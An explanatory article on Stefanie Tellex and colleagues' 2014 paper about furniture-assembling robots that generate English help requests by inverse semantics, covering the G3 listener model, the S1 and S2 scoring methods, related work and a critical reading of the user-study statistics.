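# Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics: Stefanie Tellex's work on robots that request human help

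## When a robot fails and what it needs from a person

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, a July 2014 robotics paper by Stefanie Tellex, Ross Knepper, Adrian Li, Daniela Rus and Nicholas Roy, describes how a robot that cannot finish a step of its work can tell a person nearby, in ordinary English, what to do about it. The robot searches through possible sentences, uses a statistical model to predict how a listener would interpret them, and speaks the one most likely to get the right action. Roboticists had built such models so that robots could turn a person's commands into actions, which is called forward semantics. Tellex and her co-authors ran the model from a desired action back to words, which is the "inverse semantics" of the title.

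The work began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Four of the five authors were working there in 2013, and the fifth, Li, was at the University of Cambridge. Tellex had moved to Brown University by the time the paper came out. The paper won the best paper award at the annual conference Robotics: Science and Systems, where three other papers were finalists that year, according to the Robotics Foundation's *best paper* list. The same five people published a longer account, *Recovering from failure by asking for help*, in the journal *Autonomous Robots* in August 2015, with Knepper as first author and Tellex as second.

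The problem arose in a furniture-building project. In 2013 Knepper, Rus and two other MIT researchers showed IkeaBot, a team of small robots that assembled an IKEA table without human control. The job took ten minutes, according to *MIT Robots Can Assemble Your IKEA Furniture For You* (Ackerman, 2013), and the robots had no assembly instructions. Their software worked out how to put the table together from the shapes of the parts and the assumption that every screw hole must be filled and every part used.

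Assembling a table took ten minutes when nothing went wrong. In the later experiments the robots failed about once every two minutes, so at that rate a single table would involve around five failures. Someone who knows the robots can often see the problem and fix it without being told what to do, but a stranger just sees a robot stopped next to a heap of nearly identical table legs. Tellex told Polhemus (2014), in *Stefanie Tellex Wins Best Paper Award (Video Of Her Talk Below)*, that the aim was for the robots to recover "without requiring a roboticist around to help them". The paper also describes a trained supervisor of a large team of robots on a factory floor, who may know them well but be too busy to work out what one of them needs.

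### The test system

The robots were KUKA youBots, small wheeled platforms with an arm on top. The MIT team had fitted them with a new gripper for IkeaBot. It has two wheels, joined by rubber bands, that turn in opposite directions, so it can both hold a table leg and screw it into its hole. The table was a LACK, one of IKEA's simplest, with a square top and four screw-in legs.

Building it took a plan of 48 steps. A central program, the executive, worked through the plan in order and assigned each step to one robot or a pair. Each step listed preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and postconditions, which should be true once it is over. For example, before picking up a leg, the robot must be near it and have an empty hand; afterward, the leg should be in the robot's hand. This way of writing plans comes from STRIPS, an old and widely used planning language.

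A VICON motion-capture system, the kind film studios use to record actors' movements, accurately tracked the position of every furniture part, robot body and hand, and person in the room. The robots therefore did not have to find the parts with their own cameras. Tellex and colleagues say they used the system because perception was not their subject, but it is still a large simplification. A robot in somebody's kitchen would have to use its own sensors to tell whether it had dropped something, and would sometimes be wrong.

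### How the robots notice a failure and ask

The system uses motion-capture data to compute the "state of the world", a list of true-or-false statements such as "this robot is holding that leg", "the table top is face down" and "that leg is in its hole". It refreshes the list often because things can also change in ways no robot planned, such as when a person moves a part or a robot knocks one over.

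In this scheme, a failure is a mismatch between that list and what the plan requires. Before each step, the executive checks the preconditions against the current state, and the robot acts if they all hold. After the step, the executive checks the postconditions in the same way. If any condition is false, it pauses the assembly and starts the recovery procedure.

To recover from a failure, the system first determines what a person could do to make the false statement true. It looks this up in a model that the programmers wrote in advance, which pairs conditions that can fail with physical actions that would repair them. The result, called the remedy action, is still in symbols that specify an action and the parts it concerns, which an untrained helper could not understand. The system then uses inverse semantics to turn the symbols into an English sentence, the help request. The robot speaks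 the request, and the system monitors the state of the world for up to 60 seconds.

A robot might pick up a white table leg and then drop it on the way to the table top. The executive has already moved on from the pick-up step, because the check after that step found the leg in the robot's hand. The next step is to screw the leg in, and one precondition is that the robot is holding it. When the motion-capture system shows that it isn't, the executive pauses and finds the remedy action, which is for a person to put the leg in the robot's hand (the authors call this a hand-off). The robot says "Excuse me" through its speaker, then makes a request such as "Please hand me the white table leg near you."

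If the person does so within the minute, the statement "the robot is holding the leg" becomes true. The robot says "Thank you, I'll take it from here" and screws the leg in. It then checks whether the leg is in its hole. If it isn't, the robot repeats the procedure with a different remedy action, asking the person to screw in the leg.

If the minute runs out, the robot says "Never mind, I'll take it from here." The executive records the failure, drops the step and carries on with other parts of the assembly. If any step has failed by the end of the plan, the executive makes a new plan for the same goal and carries it out, repeating this until a plan finishes without failures. A leg that nobody picked up therefore appears again in the next plan, and the robot may well ask for it a second time.

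The system checks only the state of the world, not what the person did. Someone who ignores the wording of the request and gets the leg into the gripper another way has still repaired the failure. The robots can therefore recover when helpers improvise, and in the trials people were free to step in however they thought best.

The system also does not look for the cause of a failure. The leg may have slipped, the robot may have closed its gripper in the wrong place, or another part may have been in the way. All of these leave the same statement false and lead to the same request. The programmers therefore had to foresee every kind of condition a robot might need help with, and write down what a person could do about it, but not every kind of accident that could cause it. If a failure makes no statement on the list false, the robot does not ask for help.

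The example requests cover several kinds of failure. If a robot cannot find a part it needs, a person can place the part where the robot can see it. If a part is missing from the gripper or lies on a table out of the robots' reach, the person can hand it over. If a leg is not in its hole, the person can screw it in, and if the table top is the wrong way up, the person can flip it. These are all small physical jobs that take an adult a few seconds. Almost all the difficulty for the helper is in knowing which job to do and which of several similar parts it involves.

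### Other ways for a robot to get help

Robots had asked people for help before 2014, and the earlier systems divided the work between robot and person differently. In one line of research, called sliding autonomy, a human operator could take over part of a task from a robot and then give it back. Sellner, Heger and colleagues, in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006), used three robots to build a square frame from four beams and four connectors, as a stand-in for construction in space. The system decided when to call the operator by predicting how long a task would take under robot control and under human control. The operator was somewhere else and might have been busy with another team, so after a call they first had to find out what was happening.

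In *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy*, Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues (2006) used a system that recorded video continuously and, when it called for help, showed the operator the last few seconds before the call. In their experiment, operators understood the situation fastest after 5 to 10 seconds of video from a single camera, and most accurately after 10 seconds from three cameras. An operator who is about to steer a robot from a distance needs a picture of the scene anyway, so watching the video is useful. A person in the same room who only has to pass over a table leg could learn this more directly from one sentence. Tellex and her co-authors say the main difference from their own method is that the video leaves the human to diagnose the problem, while their robots work out the remedy and state it.

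A robot can also ask for help in words that a programmer wrote beforehand. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) had eight volunteers drive a robot by remote control around a cluttered laboratory while it sent questions to their handheld computer. One question, "Can I drive through?", came with a picture from the robot's forward camera, which the researchers had assumed would make the meaning plain. One volunteer, who generally liked the questions, said this one needed to tell him more about what the robot was driving through and where. Others complained of being asked the same thing repeatedly. One set a temperature limit very high so that the robot would stop bothering her, and another stopped answering until the robot refused to move. The researchers concluded that human help is a limited resource and that people stop cooperating when a robot asks for it too often.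 Eight volunteers are too few to show how common such reactions are, but there is good reason for a robot that fails every two minutes to make each request effective.

Furniture parts make fixed wording even harder to use. For comparison, Tellex and her co-authors built a version of their system that fills in templates, with requests like "Hand me part 2" or "Attach part 2 at location 1 on part 5." It uses numbers because the motion-capture system tracks each part by an identifier and has no information about what people would call it. A helper can sometimes guess which part the robot means, for instance when only one is lying loose. A programmer could also type in a name for every part, but that becomes impractical as the number of things and places grows, and a name like "white leg" is of little use when there are four white legs in the room.

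Other researchers worked on whom to ask. The CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University carry messages and objects around an office building, but they have no arms and cannot press a lift button. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) point out that earlier robots that asked users, supervisors or passers-by for help mostly relied on someone being available or could wait indefinitely. A CoBot waits by the lift for a while, then looks for somebody in an office. It chooses the office by weighing the distance, the chance that the person is in and free, and how recently and how often that person has helped. Rosenthal and Veloso based these factors on a survey of 50 people, most of whom thought the robot should try the lift first, since anyone there would be pressing the button anyway.

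A CoBot needs the same help every day. It has no arms, so its planner can allow for needing help with the lift before the robot sets off, and "press the up button" is clear to anyone standing at a lift. The table-building robots already have a helper in the room, but they cannot predict what will go wrong or where the parts will be when it does, so the right request depends on the scene at that moment.

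### The two-page version of 2013

The idea first appeared in *Single assembly robot in search of human partner*, a short paper by Knepper, Tellex and colleagues at a conference on human-robot interaction in Tokyo in March 2013. The paper starts from the simplest form of recovery, which is to run the planner again from the current state. This usually means that the robot retries the failed step. Retrying is enough after a clumsy grasp, but the paper's example is a white leg that lies behind some black ones. If the programmer never gave the robot a way to clear legs out of its path, retrying will keep failing, whereas a person could reach over and pick the leg up.

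Knepper and colleagues drew on the philosopher H. P. Grice to decide what the robot should say. Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The last of these maxims mattered most to them. "Help me" is true and relevant, but it gives the listener far too little information. If the robot needs one particular leg, it has to single it out, as in "the white table leg that is near me". If any loose leg will do, the request should make that clear, so that the helper does not waste time looking for the right one.

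They proposed trying short sentences before long ones and running each through a model of human understanding until one had a high enough estimated chance of being understood correctly. Nobody had yet tested this on a listener. The manuscript's preliminary results section contains only the words "none so far", and the abstract lists the comparison with a plain "Help me" as a long-term goal.

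## How the robot chooses its words

Knepper and colleagues wanted to use an existing model of human understanding, the Generalized Grounding Graph (G3), which Tellex and Nicholas Roy had helped build so that robots could follow people's commands. Kollar, Tellex and colleagues (2017) give the fullest account of it in *Generalized Grounding Graphs*. They ran it on a robotic forklift, a wheelchair, a small aircraft and a household robot.

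### Forward semantics: from words to things

When a person tells the forklift "Put the pallet on the truck," G3 uses the sentence's grammar to split it into phrases. Each phrase refers to an object, place, path or event in the world, called its grounding. "The pallet" refers to a particular pallet, "on the truck" to a place, and the whole sentence to an event in which the forklift moves that pallet to that place. The robot has to work out which pallet, truck and movement the person means.

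To do this, the program tries out groundings and estimates how well each one fits its phrase. Every phrase has a correspondence variable, which is true if the phrase and the grounding match and false if they don't. For "the white table leg", the variable should be true when the grounding is a white leg and false when it is a black table top. The program estimates the probability of "true" for each phrase and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the match score of one reading of the sentence, meaning one complete choice of groundings for all its phrases:

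p(Φ | Λ, Γ, M) = p(φ₁ | λ₁, Γ₁, M) × p(φ₂ | λ₂, Γ₂, M) × …

Λ is the sentence, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are its phrases. Γ is the reading, and Γ₁, Γ₂ and so on are the groundings that each phrase involves ("on" involves two, the thing on top and the one underneath). M is the robot's model of its surroundings, with the positions and shapes of the objects. φ₁ means "the first phrase matches its groundings", and Φ means "all the phrases match". The vertical bar means "given". To follow a command, the robot looks for the reading with the highest score and carries out the action in it.

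The true-or-false variable keeps the arithmetic manageable because each phrase has only two outcomes, whose probabilities add up to one. Without the variable, the program would have to spread probability over every possible combination of groundings at once. The program can also reuse what it learns about a word like "on" in new sentences.

Kollar and colleagues had the program learn such words from training commands instead of defining them by hand. They gave it a list of geometric measurements, such as whether one object supports another, and paired each measurement with each word in the commands. For the forklift this produced 147,274 pairs, and the program learned a weight for each. If people tend to say "on" when one object supports another, the pair linking "on" to that measurement gets a large weight.

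The program also needed examples of phrases paired with groundings that do not match. The researchers made these by pairing phrases with random groundings, but a random grounding for "the pallet" is often another pallet, which fits the phrase just as well. They corrected these cases by hand, so G3 can give several objects the same high score for one phrase. A robot choosing its own words can use this to detect an ambiguous request.

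### Inverse semantics: from an action to words

In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, the program starts with the action that would fix the robot's problem and searches for a sentence to request it. A small grammar determines which sentences it can consider. The part printed in the paper has four verbs (flip, give, pick up and place), a few noun phrases such as "the white leg" and "the black table", and prepositions such as "near" and "under". The program scores the candidate sentences, and the robot speaks the best one. The grammar can also produce nonsense like "flip me", which should score badly.

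In the simplest method, S0, the robot says "Help me" without any search, whatever has gone wrong and wherever the parts are. The template method produces requests like "Hand me part 2," but it cannot estimate whether the listener can tell which part that is.

S1 uses G3 to measure how well a sentence fits the desired action. If a is that action, then

S1(Λ) = the highest p(Φ | Λ, Γ, M) among the readings Γ whose action is a.

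S1 takes the scene into account, so it gives a low score to "the black leg" when the robot needs a white one, and to "under the table" when the leg is on top of it. However, it scores a sentence only on readings in which the listener does the right thing, so it doesn't penalize a sentence that fits three different legs equally well.

S2 is the probability that a listener who interprets the sentence as G3 does will arrive at the desired action:

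S2(Λ) = p(action = a | Φ, Λ, M).

Several readings can lead to the same action, so the program adds up their probabilities. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of each reading:

p(Γ | Φ, Λ, M) = p(Φ | Γ, Λ, M) × p(Γ | Λ, M) ÷ p(Φ | Λ, M).

The first term on the right is the match score from before. The second, p(Γ | Λ, M), is the prior, which is how likely the reading was before anyone considered whether the words fit. The divisor is the sum of match score times prior over all possible readings. Tellex and colleagues assume that the prior is the same constant for every reading. It then cancels out, leaving

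S2(Λ) = (sum of the match scores of readings whose action is a) ÷ (sum of the match scores of all readings).

Tellex and her coauthors justify the constant by saying that words and groundings are independent when nobody knows whether they match. Independence means only that the words don't change how likely each grounding is, so the formula also requires all groundings to be equally likely beforehand. In a real room they often aren't. If a robot has its gripper stretched out toward one table leg, then before the robot says anything, a helper will probably guess that it wants that leg, and S2 doesn't account for this.

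### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are three white legs in the room and the robot needs the one on the black table. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out readings that fit badly, such as taking "the white leg" to mean a table top. For each leg, "Give me the white leg" scores 0.9 for the verb and 0.9 for the noun phrase, so its match score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Adding "that is on the black table" multiplies the score by 0.8 for the leg that is there and by 0.05 for each of the other two.

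| Request | Match score, wanted leg | Match score, each other leg | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

For the short request, S2 is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.81), or one in three, the same as if the listener picked a white leg at random. For the long request, it is 0.648 ÷ (0.648 + 0.0405 + 0.0405), or 0.89. The robot therefore chooses the long request when it uses S2, but the short one when it uses S1.

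S1 will always favor the shorter of two such sentences. Each extra phrase multiplies the score by a number no greater than one, so adding words can never raise it, however useful they are. S2 divides by the scores of the competing readings, so a phrase that lowers the wanted leg's score a little and the others' a lot is worth adding. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* gives the same pair of requests for a real scene from the furniture experiments, where S1 produced "Give me the white leg" and S2 "Give me the white leg that is on the black table."

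In their 2013 paper, Knepper and colleagues described the goal as minimizing entropy, a measure of the listener's uncertainty. Neither the calculation they proposed nor S2 does exactly that. Minimizing entropy would favor a sentence that clearly describes the wrong leg, because it leaves the listener in little doubt, but S2 gives that sentence a low score.

### Computing cost and training data

S2 takes much more computation than S1. To calculate the denominator, the program has to consider every way a listener could interpret each candidate sentence, which for a single sentence is as much work as understanding a command from scratch. Tellex and colleagues therefore score all the sentences with S1 first, keep the best k, and apply S2 only to those. They do not give the value of k.

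This shortcut can discard the clearest request, because S2 compares only the sentences that S1 scores highest, and S1 gives higher scores to short sentences. In the invented example, the long, clear request has an S1 score of 0.65. If enough vaguer sentences score above that, S2 never evaluates it. A larger k makes this less likely but lengthens the wait for the person standing beside the stopped robot.

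The furniture robots also needed their own training data, since people talk differently about table legs and forklift pallets. The team filmed 21 videos of people doing assembly tasks, such as screwing in a leg or handing one to someone, while the motion-capture system tracked the people and parts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small online tasks for pay, watched the videos and wrote what they would say to get someone to do the same thing. They wrote 326 requests containing 3,279 words, or about ten words each. The researchers then linked the requests to groundings in the motion-capture data and added more matching and non-matching examples for the words in their grammar.

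That is a small collection, and S2 depends heavily on how well the model interprets prepositions, because a phrase like "on the black table" is often the only thing that distinguishes one white leg from another. In the forklift tests, Kollar and colleagues found that G3 was correct on 91% of noun phrases but only 70% of phrases describing a place. Those figures come from a different set of commands, so they do not measure the furniture model, but they suggest that the robots' listener model was weakest on phrases describing a place, the kind S2 needs most.

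### Does the method find the shortest clear request?

Tellex and colleagues say their method finds "the pithiest unambiguous natural language request" and that a preference for shorter sentences emerges from the model on its own. That preference does emerge in S1, which does not check for ambiguity, but the formula for S2, which does check, has no penalty for length.

Suppose the grammar in the invented example also allowed a second description, as in "Give me the white leg that is near me and on the black table", and that "near me" multiplied the score by 0.7 for the wanted leg and 0.5 for each of the others. The wanted leg's score would fall to 0.45, but S2 would rise from 0.89 to 0.92, so a robot using S2 would choose the longer sentence, though few listeners would notice the gain. It would keep adding descriptions as long as each fitted the wanted leg slightly better than the others.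 If a phrase fitted all three legs equally well, S2 would stay the same, so the formula would not penalize the extra words.

The search keeps the requests short in two ways. The grammar limits how much a sentence can contain, and the printed rules allow only one prepositional phrase. The k candidates also come from S1, which penalizes every added phrase. The search that Knepper and colleagues proposed in 2013 limited length more directly. It tried sentences from short to long and stopped at the first one that was clear enough. With a threshold of 0.85, it would stop at "on the black table" and never try "near me". The 2014 paper has no such stopping rule. Its method picks the sentence most likely to work among the k that best fit the action, which will often be short but is not guaranteed to be.

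### Speakers in other models

Other researchers who model speakers do penalize length in the formula. The best-known family is the rational speech-act models, which linguists and cognitive scientists use to explain how people get more from a sentence than its literal meaning. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) illustrates them with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A literal listener who hears "blue" is equally likely to choose either blue shape, but one who hears "circle" can choose only the blue circle. A speaker who wants the listener to pick the blue circle should prefer "circle". The model scores each utterance by the logarithm of the listener's chance of picking the right object, minus a penalty for the utterance. It then turns the scores into probabilities, so the speaker usually chooses the better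 word but sometimes the other. S2 uses the same literal listener but leaves out the penalty and the randomness.

A penalty for length would settle the case of the extra phrase. The speaker in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024), which compares language models with a rational speech-act model, divides the listener's chance of success by the length of the utterance. If length means the number of words, the three requests in the invented example score 0.33 ÷ 5 = 0.067, 0.89 ÷ 11 = 0.081 and 0.92 ÷ 14 = 0.066. The middle request scores highest, and most people would call it the shortest clear one. But the result depends on the size of the penalty, so a robot's designer would have to decide how many extra words are worth using to avoid a mistake.

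Golland, Liang and Klein (2010), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Generating Spatial Descriptions*, tested whether people understand a program's descriptions better when it models the listener. Their program described objects in 43 virtual rooms by their position, as in "on the table", and Mechanical Turk workers clicked on the object they thought it meant. The workers found the right object 38% of the time when the program had learned to imitate human descriptions without modeling a listener, and 53% of the time when it chose the description that a model of the listener was most likely to interpret correctly. The furniture robots take the same step four years later, from S1 to S2, but they produce whole requests with a verb instead of only descriptions of objects.

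Golland and colleagues then allowed longer descriptions, such as "on something that is right of the lamp", and assumed that the listener might lose focus with each added part and guess at random. Without this penalty for length, the program always used the longer form and succeeded 51.0% of the time. It succeeded 51.8% of the time with only short descriptions and 54.5% with a penalty tuned on separate rooms. The gain is small, and it disappeared when the researchers barred the program from naming the 30% of objects nearest the target, which made long descriptions harder to avoid. Still, it is some evidence that listeners make more mistakes when a speaker ignores the length of its descriptions.

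The labels S1, S2 and "reflex" mean different things in different papers. The speaker that Scontras and colleagues call S1 reasons about a literal listener, so it corresponds to S2 in the robot work. Golland and colleagues call any speaker that ignores the listener a "reflex" speaker, which would include Tellex's S1, whereas Tellex and colleagues use "speaking by reflex" only for the fixed "Help me" of S0. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), which Tellex co-authored, uses S1 and S2 differently from her earlier work, to choose among requests that people wrote. Its S1 scores the task information in a request, and its S2 adds a general model of listener success trained on the results of human trials.

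Rational speech-act models also include a listener who thinks about why the speaker chose those words. In the example with the shapes, this listener hears "blue" and assigns the square a probability of 60%, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". G3 has no such listener. A person who hears "Give me the white leg" may reason that the robot would have mentioned the black table if it wanted the leg lying there. S2 would still assign all three legs the same probability.

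### Requests that refer to the past

S2 can only choose among the descriptions its grammar provides, all of which describe the scene as it is now. In a warehouse full of identical pallets, there may be no way to identify one pallet by its current location. Gong and Zhang (2018), in *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans*, therefore extended the grammar to cover where things used to be, as in "Please pick up the cup beside the oven that was on the dining table".

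Their program stores several earlier states of the scene. It matches "beside the oven" against the current state and "was on the dining table" against an earlier one, then applies the S2 formula to the whole sentence. Since "was" doesn't specify a time, the program averages the scores for all the stored states the phrase could refer to. A description that was true throughout the stored period therefore scores higher than one that was true only for a moment.

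Gong and Zhang compared this method with ordinary inverse semantics in 83 simulated scenes with forklifts, trailers and pallets. Mechanical Turk workers saw the present scene and three earlier ones in order, read a request, and chose the object it referred to. They were right 56% of the time with ordinary inverse semantics and 67% of the time when the request could refer to one earlier state. In one scene, the ordinary method produced "Pick up the tire pallet to the right of the forklift", although the pallet stood among several others. The extended method described it as the one "which was in front of a trailer".

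When requests could refer to two earlier states, the success rate was only 58%. One such request identified the pallet as having been left of a trailer at one moment and in front of it at another. Gong and Zhang suggest that the shortcuts in their search may have introduced errors as the sentences grew more complex, or that people prefer shorter sentences. Their formula, like S2, does not penalize length. The workers had also just seen the earlier scenes, whereas a helper who had just entered the room would not have.

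## How well people understood the requests

Tellex and her co-authors compared every method in an online test, where workers only had to work out what a robot wanted. They also ran a live study in which people in the same room as the robots had to understand each request and carry it out. This study compared just two methods, S2 and a fixed request for help.

### The online test

A Mechanical Turk worker saw a picture of a robot, a person and some furniture parts, and read a request from the robot. The worker could not step into the picture and help, so the researchers had filmed an actor doing five different things in the same scene, and the worker picked the video that best matched the request. Four scenes with five actions each gave twenty actions to ask for, and every method had to produce a request for each of them. The researchers also wrote twenty requests by hand, trying out wordings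 on Mechanical Turk to make them clear. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* gives these results:

| Type of request | Correct choices | 95% margin of error | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me" (S0) | 21.0% | ±8.0 | 100 |
| Template | 47.0% | ±5.7 | 300 |
| S1 | 52.3% | ±5.7 | 300 |
| S2 | 64.3% | ±5.4 | 300 |
| Hand-written | 94.0% | ±4.7 | 100 |

"Help me" did about as well as guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. The templates did much better, probably because the verb alone rules out some of the videos, even though no worker could know which part was "part 2". In one scene, three videos showed the actor putting a table leg in the robot's hand, taken from on, under or beside a table. In the other two, the actor held the leg or put it on the floor. "Hand me part 2" fits only the first three, so a worker who guesses among them will be right a third of the time.

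S1 scored only five points higher than the templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. S2 scored twelve points higher than S1 and 43 points higher than "Help me." Most of the 43-point improvement came from naming an action and describing a part, and a little over a quarter came from modeling the listener.

The paper calls S2's improvement significant (p = 0.002) but does not say which method S2 was compared with. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The comparison was probably with S1, because a t-test on the published percentages gives about 0.003 for S2 against S1 and less than 0.0001 for S2 against the templates.

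That calculation and the margins of error in the table both treat the 300 answers for each method as independent. But the answers cover only twenty requests, each read by fifteen people, and people reading the same bad request will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where each request works for everyone or for no one, S2's score would amount to about 13 good requests out of 20 and S1's to 10 or 11, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases, but the paper does not break down the results by request, so it doesn't show where.

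Even with S2, most of the remaining errors came from ambiguous wording. Many workers confused "the white leg that is near the black table" with the one under it, which is reasonable, since a leg under a table is also near it. Tellex and colleagues suggest adding prepositions such as "next to" to the grammar. That would help if the program had scored "near" poorly but had no better wording available. If it instead wrongly predicted that people would take "near" to mean "beside", the fault is in the listener model, which might misjudge new prepositions too. Comparing each request's S2 score with its actual success rate would show which happened, but the paper does not report the scores.

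The hand-written requests were clear for nearly every action, so the scenes themselves were not the problem. These requests also used a richer vocabulary. One asked for a leg to be put into its hole but not screwed in, and the printed part of the robots' grammar has no verb for inserting or screwing.

### Other evidence that a listener model helps

The twelve-point gain is easier to believe because similar methods have produced gains elsewhere. Golland and colleagues had already found a fifteen-point gain with their virtual rooms. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017), neural networks replace the grammar and G3. One set of networks proposes up to 20 versions of each sentence, and another estimates how likely a reader is to carry out the intended actions after reading each version. The program picks a sentence using a weighted combination of the scores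 from both sets.

Mechanical Turk workers then followed the directions in four simulated tasks, with 50 examples of each. When the program chose sentences without the listener model, workers reached the right result 62.8% of the time in a route-following task and 29.3% to 60.0% of the time in the other three. With the listener model, they succeeded 75.2% of the time in the route-following task and 69.3% to 88.0% of the time in the others. The gains ranged from 12.4 to 46 percentage points and were larger in tasks where the original directions had worked less well. In a task about arranging shapes, people followed the program's directions correctly more often than directions written by other people (88% against 66%), partly because the human writers sometimes forgot to say where a shape should go.

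These were different programs doing different tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how good the furniture robots' own model was. In Gong and Zhang's forklift scenes, ordinary inverse semantics succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the furniture test. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the workers in the forklift test chose among objects instead of videos.

### The live study

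Sixteen people took part in the live study for fifteen minutes each, eight per group. They sat behind a whiteboard with an assembly task of their own, and the researchers told them to help the robots only when asked. In one group the robots said "Please help me" whatever had gone wrong, and in the other they used S2. Participants first received a list of actions that might help. They also practiced hand-offs, because people in earlier trials had struggled to put parts in the gripper. A large screen showed everything the robots said, so participants didn't have to rely on understanding the synthetic speech.

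Each session began with a table top upside down and a part out of the robots' reach, so some failures were certain. Others, such as a leg slipping out of a gripper, were unplanned. The robots made 102 requests, and participants fulfilled 76 of them within the 60-second limit, although experimenters repeatedly had to step in to keep the system running.

| Measure | "Please help me" | S2 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
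| Help given without errors | 57.1% | 77.6% | 0.039 |
| Requests fulfilled in time | 70.3% | 80% | 0.174 |
| Average time, excluding hand-offs | 33.3 s | 25.1 s | 0.092 |

Only the first difference is significant. Tellex and colleagues think overall success changed less because people had a full minute to try things. Someone who hears "Please help me", hands over the wrong leg and then finds the right one has still fulfilled the request, but with an error. On this reading, S2 mainly helped people make fewer wrong attempts before getting it right.

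Even that result is tentative, because a p-value of 0.039 is weaker evidence when it comes from one of three comparisons. The paper also does not specify whether its tests treat each request or each person as a separate observation, which matters because requests to the same person are not independent. With eight people in a group, one or two unusually quick or confused helpers could shift the averages substantially.

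Participants' opinions differed more clearly. Those who heard S2 requests rated the robots higher at communicating their needs (p = 0.001). People in the other group often complained that they did not know what the robots wanted, even when they had helped successfully. One wrote that it was "unclear which ones of the robots has the problem". The S2 group also more strongly preferred assembling two kits in parallel with the robots to working on one kit together. The paper reports this result as significant too, but the p-value is 0.056, just above the usual threshold.

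The introduction to *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* says that people follow inverse semantics requests "more quickly and accurately" than generic or template requests. The evidence for "more quickly" is weak. The live study found no significant difference in time compared with "Please help me" and had no template group. The online test included templates but measured only whether people chose the right video. The abstract claims more cautiously that the approach makes human help more effective than static requests do. The result for errors supports that claim, but not very strongly.

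The live study also cannot show that the listener model helped. "Please help me" leaves out the action and the object, and S2 supplies both, so a robot using S1 or even a template might have done nearly as well. In the online test, those two methods achieved most of S2's improvement over "Help me". They might do even better in a real room, where a person can see which leg has just fallen on the floor. A third group hearing S1 requests would have settled this, but the study would have needed more participants, since the difference between S1 and S2 is probably smaller than the one the researchers were looking for.

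### People who understand but cannot help

Hand-offs made up 50 of the 102 requests, and they stayed difficult even after practice. Better wording could not help much, because a person may know which leg the robot needs and still fail to get it into the gripper.

S2 estimates whether a listener will identify the right action, but not whether the listener can perform it. Tellex and colleagues suggest that a robot able to predict trouble with hand-offs could ask the person to put the part on the ground nearby instead. The robot would then have to consider the helper when choosing the remedy action as well as when choosing the words, whereas their system chooses the action before it searches for a sentence.

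Tellex and her colleagues also acknowledge that the robots used one model for everybody, although people differ in their abilities and willingness to help. The model learned from requests written by Mechanical Turk workers, so it was built around a listener who was roughly an average of those workers. Some participants in the live study asked the robots questions when a request was unclear. The robots could not answer, so the first request had to be clear to whoever heard it.

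### Listeners who know more or less

In September 2026, Ekpo and colleagues published a test of what happens when people with different knowledge receive the same request. They had 240 people play a browser game, 62 as speakers and 178 as listeners. The speakers played the robot and wrote requests for help. Each listener read a request and tried to carry it out in the game, usually within three minutes, and could not ask questions.

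The researchers labeled 53 listeners experts and 125 novices, based only on how much information the game gave them. In one task, listeners had to drive a robot to a hidden goal, and only experts saw which key did what. In another, they had to connect two robot parts with invented names, such as "Vornak" and "Torvin", that only experts could see. In a third, they had to find an object in a building. Experts saw the room and object labels from the start, while novices learned a room's name only by entering it. The last task combined finding a room with connecting parts. Novices rated themselves slightly more familiar with robots than experts did, so prior experience is unlikely to explain the experts' advantage.

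At least one expert and one novice tried each of 321 requests. Experts succeeded with 76.9% of them and novices with 60.1%. Cases where experts succeeded and novices failed were about three times as common as the reverse. Across all 1,302 attempts, the gap was wider, at 76.2% to 47.9%, but the two groups were not reading the same set of requests, so the figures for the 321 shared requests are a fairer comparison.

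If each request is treated as independent, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < .0001). But each listener attempted several tasks, so a few very good or very poor listeners could have influenced many of the results. The difference was still significant in two checks that allowed for this (p = .0106 and p = .0294), but not in a third, which compared the listeners' overall success rates (p = .0759). The experts' advantage is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the first p-value suggests.

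The gap between the groups was largest when listeners had to connect parts. A novice could look at the screen for the full three minutes without learning which part was the Vornak. When the task was to fetch an object, novices could partly compensate by walking around, and the difference was not significant (p = .38).

The wording mattered a great deal in the parts task:

| What the request contained | Expert success | Novice success | Requests |
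|---|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 88.9% | 7.3% | 19 |
| Names and visible features | 93.6% | 57.9% | 43 |
| Visible features only | 85.7% | 68.8% | 43 |

The name of a part is about as clear as a description can be to an expert, so a listener model based on experts would give it a very high score, but to a novice it is no better than "Hand me part 2". No single prediction of success can be right for both. The speakers chose their own wording, so the table does not prove that adding a color or shape caused the improvement. But because the names were invented, it is hard to see how a novice could succeed without a color or shape to go by.

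A robot that does not know who is listening would have to weigh these figures by how common each kind of listener is. Adding visible features to a name seems worthwhile for both novices and experts. It is less clear whether to keep the name, because requests without names did better with novices and worse with experts. If the percentages are taken at face value, including the name helps overall only when more than about 58% of potential helpers know it. There were too few requests for the exact figure to mean much, but it shows that the best wording can depend on who is likely to be in the room.

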